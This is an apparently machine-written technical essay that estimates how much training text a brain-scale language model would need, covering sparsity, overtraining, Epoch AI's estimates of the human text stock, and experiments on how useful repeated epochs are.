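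The sharpest disagreement is over the training runs behind Farseer, a scaling law with nine fitted constants to Chinchilla's five. In the discussion under Nesov's later post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031* (2026), a commenter pointed out that Chinchilla's formula misses these runs systematically at both ends of their range, and concluded that the best ratio should be higher at large budgets. *Skaling* (2026) uses the same runs and reaches the opposite conclusion. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Chinchilla's formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter on this data, while Skaling's gives 20 to 40. *Skaling* also estimates the best ratio without fitting a formula, directly from the differences in loss between neighbouring runs. This ratio falls with compute too, which gives Skaling's answer some independent support.

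Nesov replied to the commenter that the Farseer experiments stopped at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and that without better evidence he expects the ratio to stay fairly stable. For budgets around 10^25 FLOP, a ratio of about 40 looks reasonable, since Skaling's range and Meta's prediction agree there. A dense brain-scale model would need at least a million times more compute than that, and nobody has good evidence about whether the ratio rises or falls over that range.

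### How a sparse model works

A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part lets each token use information from the tokens before it. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and in a large model it holds most of the parameters. A dense model uses all of these parameters for every token.

The usual kind of sparse model is a mixture of experts, which replaces a layer's single feed-forward part with many parallel ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert. The few highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The other experts stay idle for that token but may process the next one. Training adjusts the router along with the experts, and developers also have to stop it from sending nearly all tokens to the same few experts.

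If a layer has 64 experts and uses two per token, its experts do 1/32 of the arithmetic they would do if all of them ran. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is a current example, with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion, or about 1 in 29, are active.

A sparse model's training compute depends on its active parameters, with C ≈ 6 × N_active × D, because the idle parameters take up memory but add almost no arithmetic. Abnar and colleagues compared this approximation with a detailed count of operations and found close agreement at every level of sparsity. On a fixed compute budget, a developer can use more active parameters only by training on fewer tokens, so researchers usually calculate a sparse model's ratio as tokens per active parameter.

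### Sparser models need more tokens per active parameter

In their main experiment, Abnar and colleagues trained models with 0 to 98 percent of their experts inactive, using compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total number of parameters rose, but the best number of active parameters fell, so the same budget allowed training on more tokens.

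This makes intuitive sense because, if 1 expert in 32 is active, the average expert is trained on only one token in 32. The model therefore needs much more text to train its experts well.

Nesov read off one of their charts that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about 3 times as high as for a dense model when 1 in 8 parameters is active, and about 6 times as high when 1 in 32 is active. Multiplying Llama 3's 40 tokens per parameter by 6 gives 240 tokens per active parameter.

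The factor of 6 is uncertain. The formula that Abnar and colleagues fitted to their own runs gives about 3.5 for 1 in 32, at a budget of 10^20 FLOP. Sarkar, Tang and Zha at Amazon fitted a similar formula to models with up to 79 billion total parameters (*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, 2026). Their formula gives nearly 8 when extended to a dense model, which is outside the range they tested. Six is a fair middle value for small models, but it may be different for large ones.

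### A sparse model the size of the brain

A short forum calculation applies the same factors to the brain. It takes 250 trillion synapses as total parameters, in line with the range scaled up from the neocortex, and assumes that 1 in 32 is active, which leaves 7.8 trillion active parameters. It then multiplies Llama 3's 40 tokens per parameter by 6 for sparsity and by 1.5 because the ratio in Meta's trend rises by half with a thousand times more compute. This gives 360 tokens per active parameter, rounded to 350. The model would therefore need 7.8 × 10^12 × 350 = 2.7 × 10^15 training tokens and about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP.

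At 10^15 total parameters, the sparse model has 3.1 × 10^13 active parameters and needs 1.1 × 10^16 tokens, compared with 2 × 10^16 for a dense model under the rule of 20. It has 32 times fewer active parameters, but each needs 17.5 times as many tokens, so the data requirement falls by less than half. Training compute falls by a factor of about 60, from 1.2 × 10^32 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

This result hardly depends on the choice of 1 in 32. With 1 in 8 active, the method gives 2.3 × 10^16 tokens and 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP. The compute correction doesn't matter much either. At 2 × 10^30 FLOP, Meta's trend has risen by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.5, which makes the ratio about 460 and the requirement 1.4 × 10^16 tokens.

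The assumption that sparsity's effect is the same at every scale matters a great deal more. The two sparse-model formulas can be solved directly for 10^15 total parameters, and the results look nothing like the forum estimate:

| Basis, for 10^15 total parameters with 1 in 32 active | Tokens per active parameter | Training tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum estimate (40 × 6 × 1.5) | 350 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
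| Formula of Sarkar and colleagues | 2.5 | 8 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Formula of Abnar and colleagues | 0.2 | 6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

In both formulas, the penalty for limited data shrinks much faster with scale than the penalty for limited parameters, so a very large model needs hardly more data than a large one. The 2020 law had the same feature, gave a similarly tiny 3 × 10^12 tokens, and turned out to be wrong. Sarkar and colleagues also note that their runs do not determine the exponent for parameters on its own, because other constants can compensate for a change in it. Abnar and colleagues' formula explains 99 percent of the variation in the runs they fitted, but only 68 percent in the 98-percent-sparse models they held back as a test, and a model with 1 in 32 active is almost that sparse. I would not plan a dataset around either number. They do show that the forum estimate's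 350 depends on applying a dense model's trend to sparse ones, when the direct evidence on sparse models points the other way.

The case for extreme sparsity is also weaker when total size is fixed, as it is in a brain-based forecast. Sparser models do better when total size can grow, but at a fixed size, Abnar and colleagues found that the best sparsity generally falls as the training budget rises, so a developer with plenty of compute should activate more of the model. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the best active share at 40 percent for a model of 30 billion parameters and 22 percent for one of 671 billion. Continuing that decline to 10^15 parameters gives about 5 percent, or 1 in 19. The paper also finds that the last gains before the optimum are small and require a lot of compute, which is a reason to stop at a lower share.

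Loss may also be the wrong target. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested sparse models on reasoning problems and found that accuracy peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter. Tasks that rely on memory did better with more parameters and less data per parameter. The forum estimate works out to only 11 tokens per total parameter. If the reasoning result held at brain scale, the requirement would return to 2 × 10^16 tokens, or 20 for every parameter, including idle ones.

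Some of the 60-fold saving in compute would also be lost in practice, because chips holding different experts have to exchange data constantly. In Sarkar and colleagues' simulation of a 512-chip cluster, their sparsest model took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as their least sparse one.

These estimates treat synapses as total parameters. If synapses corresponded to active parameters instead, a model with 10^15 active parameters would need 3.5 × 10^17 tokens at the forum's ratio. Treating them as total parameters fits better with Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. At ten runs a second and two operations per active parameter, the sparse model performs about 6 × 10^14 FLOP per second, while a dense model of the same total size would perform 2 × 10^16.

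### Overtraining

The compute-optimal rule counts only the cost of training, but a popular model can cost more to run than to train. Developers therefore train smaller models on more tokens than the rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters. Meta trained it on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, 95 times the recommended 20.

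Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model half the compute-optimal size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. Training then takes 26 percent more compute, but each later use takes half as much. The smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 1.6 times as many tokens in use as the larger model would have needed in training. A model a quarter of the optimal size needs 18 times the tokens. Below about a seventh of the optimal size, no amount of text is enough, because the loss added by having too few parameters is already greater than the loss added by the larger model's limits on parameters and data combined.

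Halving a model's parameter count while multiplying its training tokens by 2.5 raises the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold. A model with 10^15 parameters, overtrained to that degree, would need 100 tokens per parameter, or a total of 10^17. At the small Llama model's ratio, a dense brain-scale model would need 1.9 × 10^18 tokens, and a sparse one with 1 in 32 parameters active would need 6 × 10^16.

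A shortage of text pushes developers in the opposite direction, towards models that are too large for their data. In a 2026 forecast, Nesov predicts a model in 2031 with 1.4 × 10^15 total parameters, 48 trillion of them active, and a training budget of 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP. With unlimited data, that budget would call for only 12 trillion active parameters and 3 × 10^15 tokens. Nesov assumes that developers will have just 2 × 10^14 unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, and will compensate by repeating the data about four times and building a model with four times as many active parameters. The model would train on about 16 tokens per active parameter, and it would reach the size of the brain largely because of the data shortage.

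## How much human text exists and when it runs out

The best-known estimate of how much text people have written comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published it in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and rebuilt it almost entirely in 2024. The revised estimate puts the text on the indexed web, the pages search engines can find, at about 510 trillion tokens (5.1 × 10^14). Under the rule of 20, a dense brain-scale model needs 2 × 10^16 tokens, roughly 40 times as many.

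### Counting the indexed web

The estimate for the indexed web is a product of three factors:

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index from search results. They measured how common 100 different words are in a large sample of web pages, then looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word occurs in 1 percent of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimate from any single word is noisy. The median of the 100 estimates was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate also depends on which Google interface is used, because the ordinary search page shows about half as many results for the same words as the programming interface they used.

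The other two factors, bytes per page and bytes per token, are easier to measure. Common Crawl is a free archive of the web, run by a nonprofit, and most open training sets come from it. Its average page had 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, so Villalobos and colleagues used 7,000. A token is about 4 bytes.

Multiplying 250 billion by 7,000 and dividing by 4 gives 440 trillion tokens. The published median is slightly higher, at 510 trillion, presumably because it comes from a simulation that draws each factor from the whole of a skewed range. The 95 percent interval is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the number of pages. Common Crawl has about 75 billion distinct addresses, which gives 130 trillion tokens (100 to 260 trillion). These tokens are the firmest part of the estimate because anyone can download them.

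Google and Common Crawl may both miss text in languages other than English. About 45 percent of Common Crawl's pages are in English, while one outside count puts English at 20 percent of the web. If the outside count is right, the true total could be up to 2.25 times as large, which is still inside the interval.

The web's growth is harder to estimate than its size. By the search-result method, Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, though people keep adding pages. Between 2 and 16 percent of links stop working each year, which may offset the additions. Google may also keep its index at a fixed size by replacing the least useful pages with better ones. Villalobos and colleagues estimated growth of 0 to 10 percent a year. They found little sign on Twitter or Wikipedia of each user writing more, and the number of internet users grows by only 2 to 4 percent a year, so the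 top of that range looks high.

### Text behind logins

Search engines don't index most of what people type. To include social media posts and private messages, Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate on the number of internet users instead of the number of web pages. From the usage statistics of large platforms, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then assumed that the average user had always written at that rate, and added up each year's text based on how many people were online. Their estimate for the whole web, including the indexed part, is 3,100 trillion tokens (1,900 to 5,200 trillion), or about ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate.

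The inputs are rough. For social media, the paper estimates the total amount of text by dividing the text on each of four platforms by that platform's share of web traffic. Facebook's 3 billion users each write about one post and five comments a month, which comes to 100 trillion tokens over ten years. That implies 3,000 trillion tokens for all social media platforms, while the same calculation from Reddit implies 140 trillion.

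Villalobos and colleagues' estimate for messaging contains a conversion error. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and WhatsApp messages in one sample averaged 5.66 words. The paper converts this to 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. That raises the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to 260 trillion. Email could be larger still, at 625 trillion tokens a year if one email in ten is unique and has 50 words. Adding ten years of email would triple the estimate for the whole web, but the total would still be less than half of 2 × 10^16 tokens.

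Developers are unlikely to get most of this text. People wrote their messages without expecting anyone to train a model on them, and a model could repeat something private to a stranger. A company that trained on them would probably be sued. Rival companies own the platforms, so no single training run could use all of the text. Social media text is also probably lower in quality than web text on average. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even having all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets were growing so fast.

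China is already short of training data. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest platforms, do not share data with outside developers. By one count, only 1.3 percent of web content is in Chinese, compared with nearly half in English. In June 2026 the Chinese government announced a plan to build national training datasets for fields such as manufacturing and healthcare by 2028.

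### How much of it is worth training on

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or near-copies of other pages, and models do better without it. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can train on 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They base this on two studies. In one, quality filters removed about 30 percent of a web dataset, and models trained on the rest outperformed those trained on hand-picked collections. In the other, ordinary filters kept a fifth of the raw text, and the best model was trained on half of what was left. The assumed range is closer to the second result, which discarded more text.

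The estimate then allows for repetition, since a model can learn something from rereading text. Experiments suggest that repeated passes can make a dataset as useful as 3 to 15 times as much fresh text. The estimate caps this multiplier at 5 because reaching the top of the range would take an impractical number of passes.

Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and multiplying that by the credit of 4 gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion. A summary of the revised estimate, also titled *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The full paper projects about 400 trillion by 2028.

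The reduction from filtering and the credit for repeated reading nearly cancel, so the effective stock is close to the raw figure for the indexed web. But the effective stock contains only about 100 trillion distinct tokens, which a model reads several times. In a forecast for 2031, Nesov assumes much the same supply of text.

### When developers would use it all

The exhaustion date is the year when a single training run would use the whole effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues projected the growth of training sets in two ways and weighted them equally.

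The first projection extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.9 to 3. The largest training set in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If growth continued at 2.4 times a year, the largest would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years.

The second starts from the compute that developers will be able to afford. If a model has D/20 parameters, then C = 6 × (D/20) × D, so the compute-optimal number of tokens is

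D = √(20C/6)

Data therefore grows only as the square root of compute. This projection follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then falls below it, as chips, electricity and money become harder to find.

Combining the two gives a median exhaustion date of 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run that used all the available text would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which under the formula corresponds to 4.1 × 10^14 tokens and a model with 2 × 10^13 parameters. So on this forecast, text runs out when models are about one fiftieth of brain scale.

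Overtraining uses up the text sooner. If a developer trains with five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, it needs √5, or 2.2, times as much data, and the text runs out in 2027. At a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio, the text would have run out in 2025. This most extreme case assumed that developers would overtrain their largest models as heavily as Meta overtrained its smallest Llama 3, which they have not done.

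In its first estimate, in 2022, the group predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted about 10 trillion tokens of such text, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that well-filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate about fivefold, and that models could be trained on the same text several times with little harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. In 2024, the year the text was predicted to run out, Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, exceeding the group's original count. The 2024 estimate could also prove too low if someone finds a way to use the 60 to 90 percent of web text that filters discard. But using all of that text would increase the stock at most tenfold, and a brain-scale model would need a larger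 increase.

### The largest training sets of 2025 and 2026

Some developers still publish how much data they use. The *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*, a table of open models last updated in February 2026, lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout as having the most training data, at about 40 trillion tokens. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* gives 36 trillion for Alibaba's biggest model of 2025. The technical reports *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give 15.5 trillion and 33 trillion, respectively.

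| Model | Developer, year | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta, 2025 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 40 trillion | 367 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, 2025 | 1 × 10^12 | 36 trillion | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, 2025 | 1 × 10^12 | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, 2026 | 1 × 10^12 | 30.5 trillion, part images | 30 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu, 2026 | 7.4 × 10^11 | 28.5 trillion | 38 |
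| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, 2026 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 33 trillion | 21 |

All of these models are sparse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters for each token, so it trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter.

Epoch's historical trend, extended from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, gives 24 trillion for 2025 and 58 trillion for 2026. Llama 4 Scout was well above this trend, but the 2026 models in the table are well below it, and none used more training tokens than Scout. Training sets at the largest American laboratories may have kept growing, but these laboratories no longer publish their figures.

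A shortage of text probably does not explain the flattening. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the flattening to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. An Epoch AI researcher told the publication that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had. The square-root formula gives a requirement of only 58 trillion tokens for a run of that size, which is within the supply of filtered web text even without repetition.

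Published token counts are not quite comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The other tokenizers its developers tested would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. The counts also include repeated text and, for some models, a lot of synthetic data. The American company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, over 8 trillion of them synthetic. Human text therefore accounts for less of the growth in token counts since 2024 than the totals suggest.

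If training sets started growing 2.4-fold a year again from 40 trillion tokens, developers would use all 100 trillion distinct tokens of filtered text in about a year. By repeating text, they would reach the full effective stock a year and a half after that.

Epoch's range still seems to be the standard reference. In August 2026, Stan cited an Epoch estimate that high-quality public text could run out within six years. That would be by 2032, the latest year in Epoch's 2024 forecast.

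### What is changing the stock

Villalobos and colleagues counted the text on the web as of 2024, and AI has written a growing share of it since. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. The share on .com sites rose from about 1 percent before ChatGPT to over 9 percent in early 2026, while the share on .edu and .gov sites was still around 1 percent.

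Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, that figure is less certain because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date and those pages are not a random sample. A separate study of newly published websites, using the Internet Archive, also found 35 percent. The detector also makes mistakes, flagging about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were presumably written by humans. A stronger commercial detector agreed with it on 96 percent of pages, but most pages are clearly human, so high agreement is easy to reach.

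Removing a tenth of the web hardly affects a fortyfold shortfall, but AI pages could have a larger effect on the growth of human text. If they are replacing pages that people would otherwise have written, human text grows about a third more slowly than the web. If they are additional, human text grows as before, and developers only have to find it among the AI pages. Developers have started to filter their data. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated pages from the web data for its V4 models.

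Website owners are also restricting AI developers' use of their text. Stan reports that Chinese publishers are adding bans on AI training to their terms, and in 2025 the network company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Blocking mostly reduces what developers can add from now on, because it doesn't remove text from older copies of the web. Common Crawl already has few pages from sites with paywalls or logins.

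Books are one source developers can still buy. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, many second-hand. A US federal judge ruled in 2025 that training on these copies was fair use. Books provide high-quality text, but not much of it. In a collection that Villalobos and colleagues used to test tokenizers, the average book had 590,000 characters, or about 140,000 tokens. Ten million such books would contain 1.4 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of Llama 3's training set. A brain-scale model would need 140 billion different books of that length.

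### The size of the shortfall

The table compares each stock with the 2 × 10^16 tokens that the dense brain-scale model would need. The last column shows the largest model that each stock could train under the rule of 20.

| Stock | Tokens (interval) | 2 × 10^16 is larger by a factor of | Largest compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion (100–260) | 150 (77–200) | 6.5 × 10^12 parameters |
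| Indexed web | 510 trillion (130–2,100) | 39 (10–154) | 2.5 × 10^13 parameters |
| Whole web, private text included | 3,100 trillion (1,900–5,200) | 6 (4–11) | 1.6 × 10^14 parameters |
| Effective stock | 300–400 trillion (100–1,000) | 50–67 (20–200) | 1.5–2 × 10^13 parameters |

None of the intervals reaches 2 × 10^16 tokens. Using the low synapse estimate of 10^14 parameters reduces the requirement to 2 × 10^15 tokens, which is about two-thirds of the whole web but still four times the indexed web and five to seven times the effective stock. Making the model sparse lowers it less. By the forum estimate, a sparse model with 10^15 total parameters would need 1.1 × 10^16 tokens, about 22 times the indexed web.

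Human text would take decades to grow to 2 × 10^16 tokens. At 10 percent growth a year, the top of Epoch's range, the indexed web would reach that size in nearly 40 years. At 5 percent, it would take 75 years. If AI writes a third of the new pages and growth in human text falls from 10 to 6.5 percent, it would take almost 60 years. The whole web is closer to that size, but at 180 to 500 trillion tokens a year, people would still need 34 to 94 years to write the rest.

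Paying people to write the text is also impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Producing the full 2 × 10^16 tokens in one year would take 2.3 billion typists.

### What the shortfall costs in loss

A developer facing a shortfall of this size can still train the model, but it will be larger than the rule of 20 recommends for the available text. Villalobos and colleagues call this undertraining. Its effect on loss can be estimated with the corrected loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues. The last column below shows how far each model's predicted loss is above E, the loss of a perfect predictor.

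| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (6ND) | Predicted loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^14 | 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.019 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 0.012 |
| 2 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP | 0.010 |
| 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP | 0.005 |

The first two rows use all the text of the indexed web, in round numbers. With only that much text, the compute-optimal model ends up 0.019 above the floor. Making the model 40 times larger, to brain scale, lowers this to 0.012. The third row shows the best possible use of the same compute with unlimited text, which is only 0.002 better.

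Training the brain-scale model on the full 2 × 10^16 tokens would lower the loss by a further 0.0065. On average, the model would then give the correct next token a probability about 0.65 percent higher (50.3 percent instead of 50, for example). The reduction in loss is about a third of the 0.02 difference between two otherwise identical runs in OpenAI's 2020 experiments. Going by the formula alone, the model would be barely worse with 97.5 percent of the compute-optimal amount of text missing, so that amount is not a requirement.

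Villalobos and colleagues found that, with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, adding parameters can improve a model at most as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text. Reaching that limit takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They think undertraining could sustain progress, at a falling rate, for another three to six years before it levels off. On a logarithmic scale, a brain-scale model trained on 300 trillion tokens would be a little over halfway to the limit.

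There is good reason to think the true loss would be higher than the formula predicts. A model with 10^15 parameters and 5 × 10^14 tokens has half a token per parameter, close to the ratios of the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their fit. In the worst of those runs, the loss was 70 percent above the prediction. The same error here would mean a loss of about 3.1, which the formula predicts for a compute-optimal model with only 200 million parameters.

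That comparison is probably too pessimistic. The five runs used about 10^19 FLOP each, so a ratio below 0.4 means a model of more than 2 billion parameters trained on fewer than a billion tokens. Training may have ended before these models stabilized, in which case the problem was too few training steps rather than too few tokens per parameter. A model trained on 5 × 10^14 tokens would have plenty of steps. However, nobody has tested a ratio this low at a large scale.

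The formula also has no term for overfitting, which gets worse when a very large model trains on little text. OpenAI's 2020 law has one, and by that law 5 × 10^14 tokens is slightly too few to keep the overfitting penalty below 0.02. Overfitting alone would therefore add more than the 0.012 that the newer formula gives for both of its penalties together. This estimate is weak evidence, because the older law was wrong about how fast data should grow with model size.

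The figure of 5 × 10^14 tokens is also generous, because it covers the whole indexed web, including spam, while the formula comes from models trained on filtered text for a single pass. Filtering the web would leave a developer about 10^14 distinct tokens. Trained on only those, the brain-scale model would do no better than the model in the first row, which has one-fortieth as many parameters but is trained on the whole indexed web.

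Small differences in average loss can also hide large differences in ability. Most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict, whatever the model has read. If the whole 0.0065 came from one token in a thousand, such as the decisive step in an argument or a fact that few pages mention, the undertrained model would give each of those tokens a probability about 660 times lower.

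## What experiments on repeated data show

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again. The indexed web has about 5 × 10^14 tokens, so a brain-scale model would need 40 passes through it, or epochs, to reach 2 × 10^16 training tokens. Before 2023, developers trained most large language models for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating any text. In experiments since then, a second epoch has usually been almost as useful as new text, but a fortieth has usually been useless or harmful. The number of useful epochs depends mostly on the model's size relative to the amount of text and on the training recipe.

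### Four epochs and a ceiling

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. In one group of runs, they held compute fixed and varied how much of the text was new. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. A smaller model's scores on 19 language tasks also stayed level up to about four epochs and then began to drop.

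To predict the effect of more epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The passes then add up as a geometric series, which they approximated as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

Here R is the number of epochs, and D′ is the effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. The fitted value of R* is 15.4, so each pass adds about 6 percent less effective data than the one before. For the first few epochs, D′ is close to U × R, so repeated text is almost as useful as fresh text. As R grows, D′ approaches but never exceeds 16.4 × U.

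| Epochs over the indexed web | Training tokens | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^15 |
| 16 | 8 × 10^15 | 5.3 × 10^15 |
| 40 | 2 × 10^16 | 7.6 × 10^15 |
| No limit | No limit | 8.2 × 10^15 |

By this law, repeating the indexed web endlessly would be equivalent to having 41 percent of the fresh text that a brain-scale model needs. Reaching the full 2 × 10^16 effective tokens would take at least 1.2 × 10^15 unique tokens, more than twice as many as the indexed web contains.

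Under the scaling law, surplus parameters lose value as repeated data does. The compute-optimal model for one pass over the indexed web has about 2.6 × 10^13 parameters. Each parameter beyond that adds less than the one before, and a model of any size performs at best as if it had 1.6 × 10^14 fully useful parameters, 6.3 times the compute-optimal number. A developer who trained a model with 10^15 parameters on the indexed web would waste about five-sixths of them.

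The law's predicted loss can only fall or level off, which is a known defect. In the actual runs, too many epochs or parameters eventually made the loss rise. Before fitting the law, Muennighoff and colleagues removed the runs where they could see this rise. Even so, the law explains only 78 percent of the variation in the remaining runs.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also reports results for a fixed set of 100 million tokens, for which the compute-optimal single-epoch model has 7 million parameters. The lowest loss came from models 20 to 60 times that size, trained for 20 to 60 epochs with about 7,000 times the compute. Those models have between 1.4 and 4.2 parameters per unique token. A model with 10^15 parameters trained on the indexed web would have two, so it would not be oversized by the standard of this experiment.

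### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues inferred the value of a repeat from one formula fitted to many runs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it run by run. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on between 5 and 300 training tokens per parameter, for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. This made a grid of 175 runs. For each size they also had a curve of loss against the amount of fresh text, on which they could look up how much fresh text would have matched a given repeated run. They call that amount U_eq, and define the value of a repeated token as

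value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

The value is 1 if repeated text is as good as fresh text and 0 if it adds nothing. In a longer experiment outside the grid, a model with 59 million parameters was trained for two passes over 25 billion tokens. Its loss matched that of a single pass over 46.2 billion fresh tokens, so the 25 billion repeated tokens were equivalent to 21.2 billion fresh ones, a value of 0.85. This estimate is sensitive to small errors in the loss because the loss curve is flat there. A change of 0.002 in the measured loss, about the size of the noise, could move the value as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12.

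Across the grid, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The value of later epochs depended on how much training each parameter received. At 300 training tokens per parameter, repeats still had an average value of about 0.65 after eight epochs. At 5 tokens per parameter, their value had dropped to zero or below, meaning the model would have done as well or better with one pass. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs directly with a single pass over the same text. In 21 of them, the loss ended higher than after the single pass, which no formula that merely discounts repeated tokens can reproduce.

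They then compared each repeated run with an equally long run on entirely fresh text. The extra loss from repetition depended on one quantity,

z = (R − 1) × N / U

which is the number of extra epochs times the number of parameters per unique token. (N here includes the embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary.) The extra loss was 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, so it was nearly proportional to z, and this explained 96 percent of the variation. Bits per byte measure the loss per byte of text instead of per token, and 0.01 of them is about 0.03 in the per-token loss used so far.

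From the measured values, Chai and Xiong also calculated a critical epoch count, R_c, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The count hardly varied with model size. According to the fit, a developer with a fixed dataset and growing compute should increase model size and epochs together, and the loss stops falling near R_c epochs.

Replaying each section of the text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with repeating the whole text from start to finish. Computer code tolerated fewer repeats than prose, probably because code is more predictable.

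### Applying the limit to a brain-scale model

At 20 training tokens per parameter, the formula gives R_c = 2.7 × 20^0.24, or about 5.5 epochs. Repeating the indexed web that many times gives 2.8 × 10^15 training tokens, enough to train a model with 1.4 × 10^14 parameters. That count is above the low synapse estimate of 10^14 but far below 10^15. A model with 10^15 parameters would need 2 × 10^16 / 5.5 = 3.6 × 10^15 unique tokens, which is seven times the indexed web and somewhat more than the estimate for the whole web including private messages.

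At up to 20 tokens per parameter, the measured limits were between 4.0 and 5.3 epochs, slightly below what the formula gives. Using them lowers the size of the largest model to between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^14 parameters and raises the data needed for a brain-scale model to between 3.8 and 5 × 10^15 unique tokens. The formula's limit is also generous, because repeated text is worth only half as much as fresh text by that point. The 2.8 × 10^15 training tokens are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^15 fresh ones.

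A more serious problem is that the limit may shrink as models grow. If text grows in proportion to the model, z stays the same, and so does the loss that a given number of repeats adds. But the benefit of more text shrinks with scale, falling as D^−0.188 in Chai and Xiong's fit, or by about 40 percent from the smallest model in the grid to the largest. The loss added by repetition fell by a similar amount over that range, but only because embeddings shrank from 53 to 15 percent of the parameters, which lowered z. That share cannot fall much further in larger models. If the benefit keeps shrinking up to 1.4 × 10^14 parameters and the added loss does not, even a second epoch is worth less than half as much as fresh text, and a brain-scale model would need at least 10^16 unique tokens.

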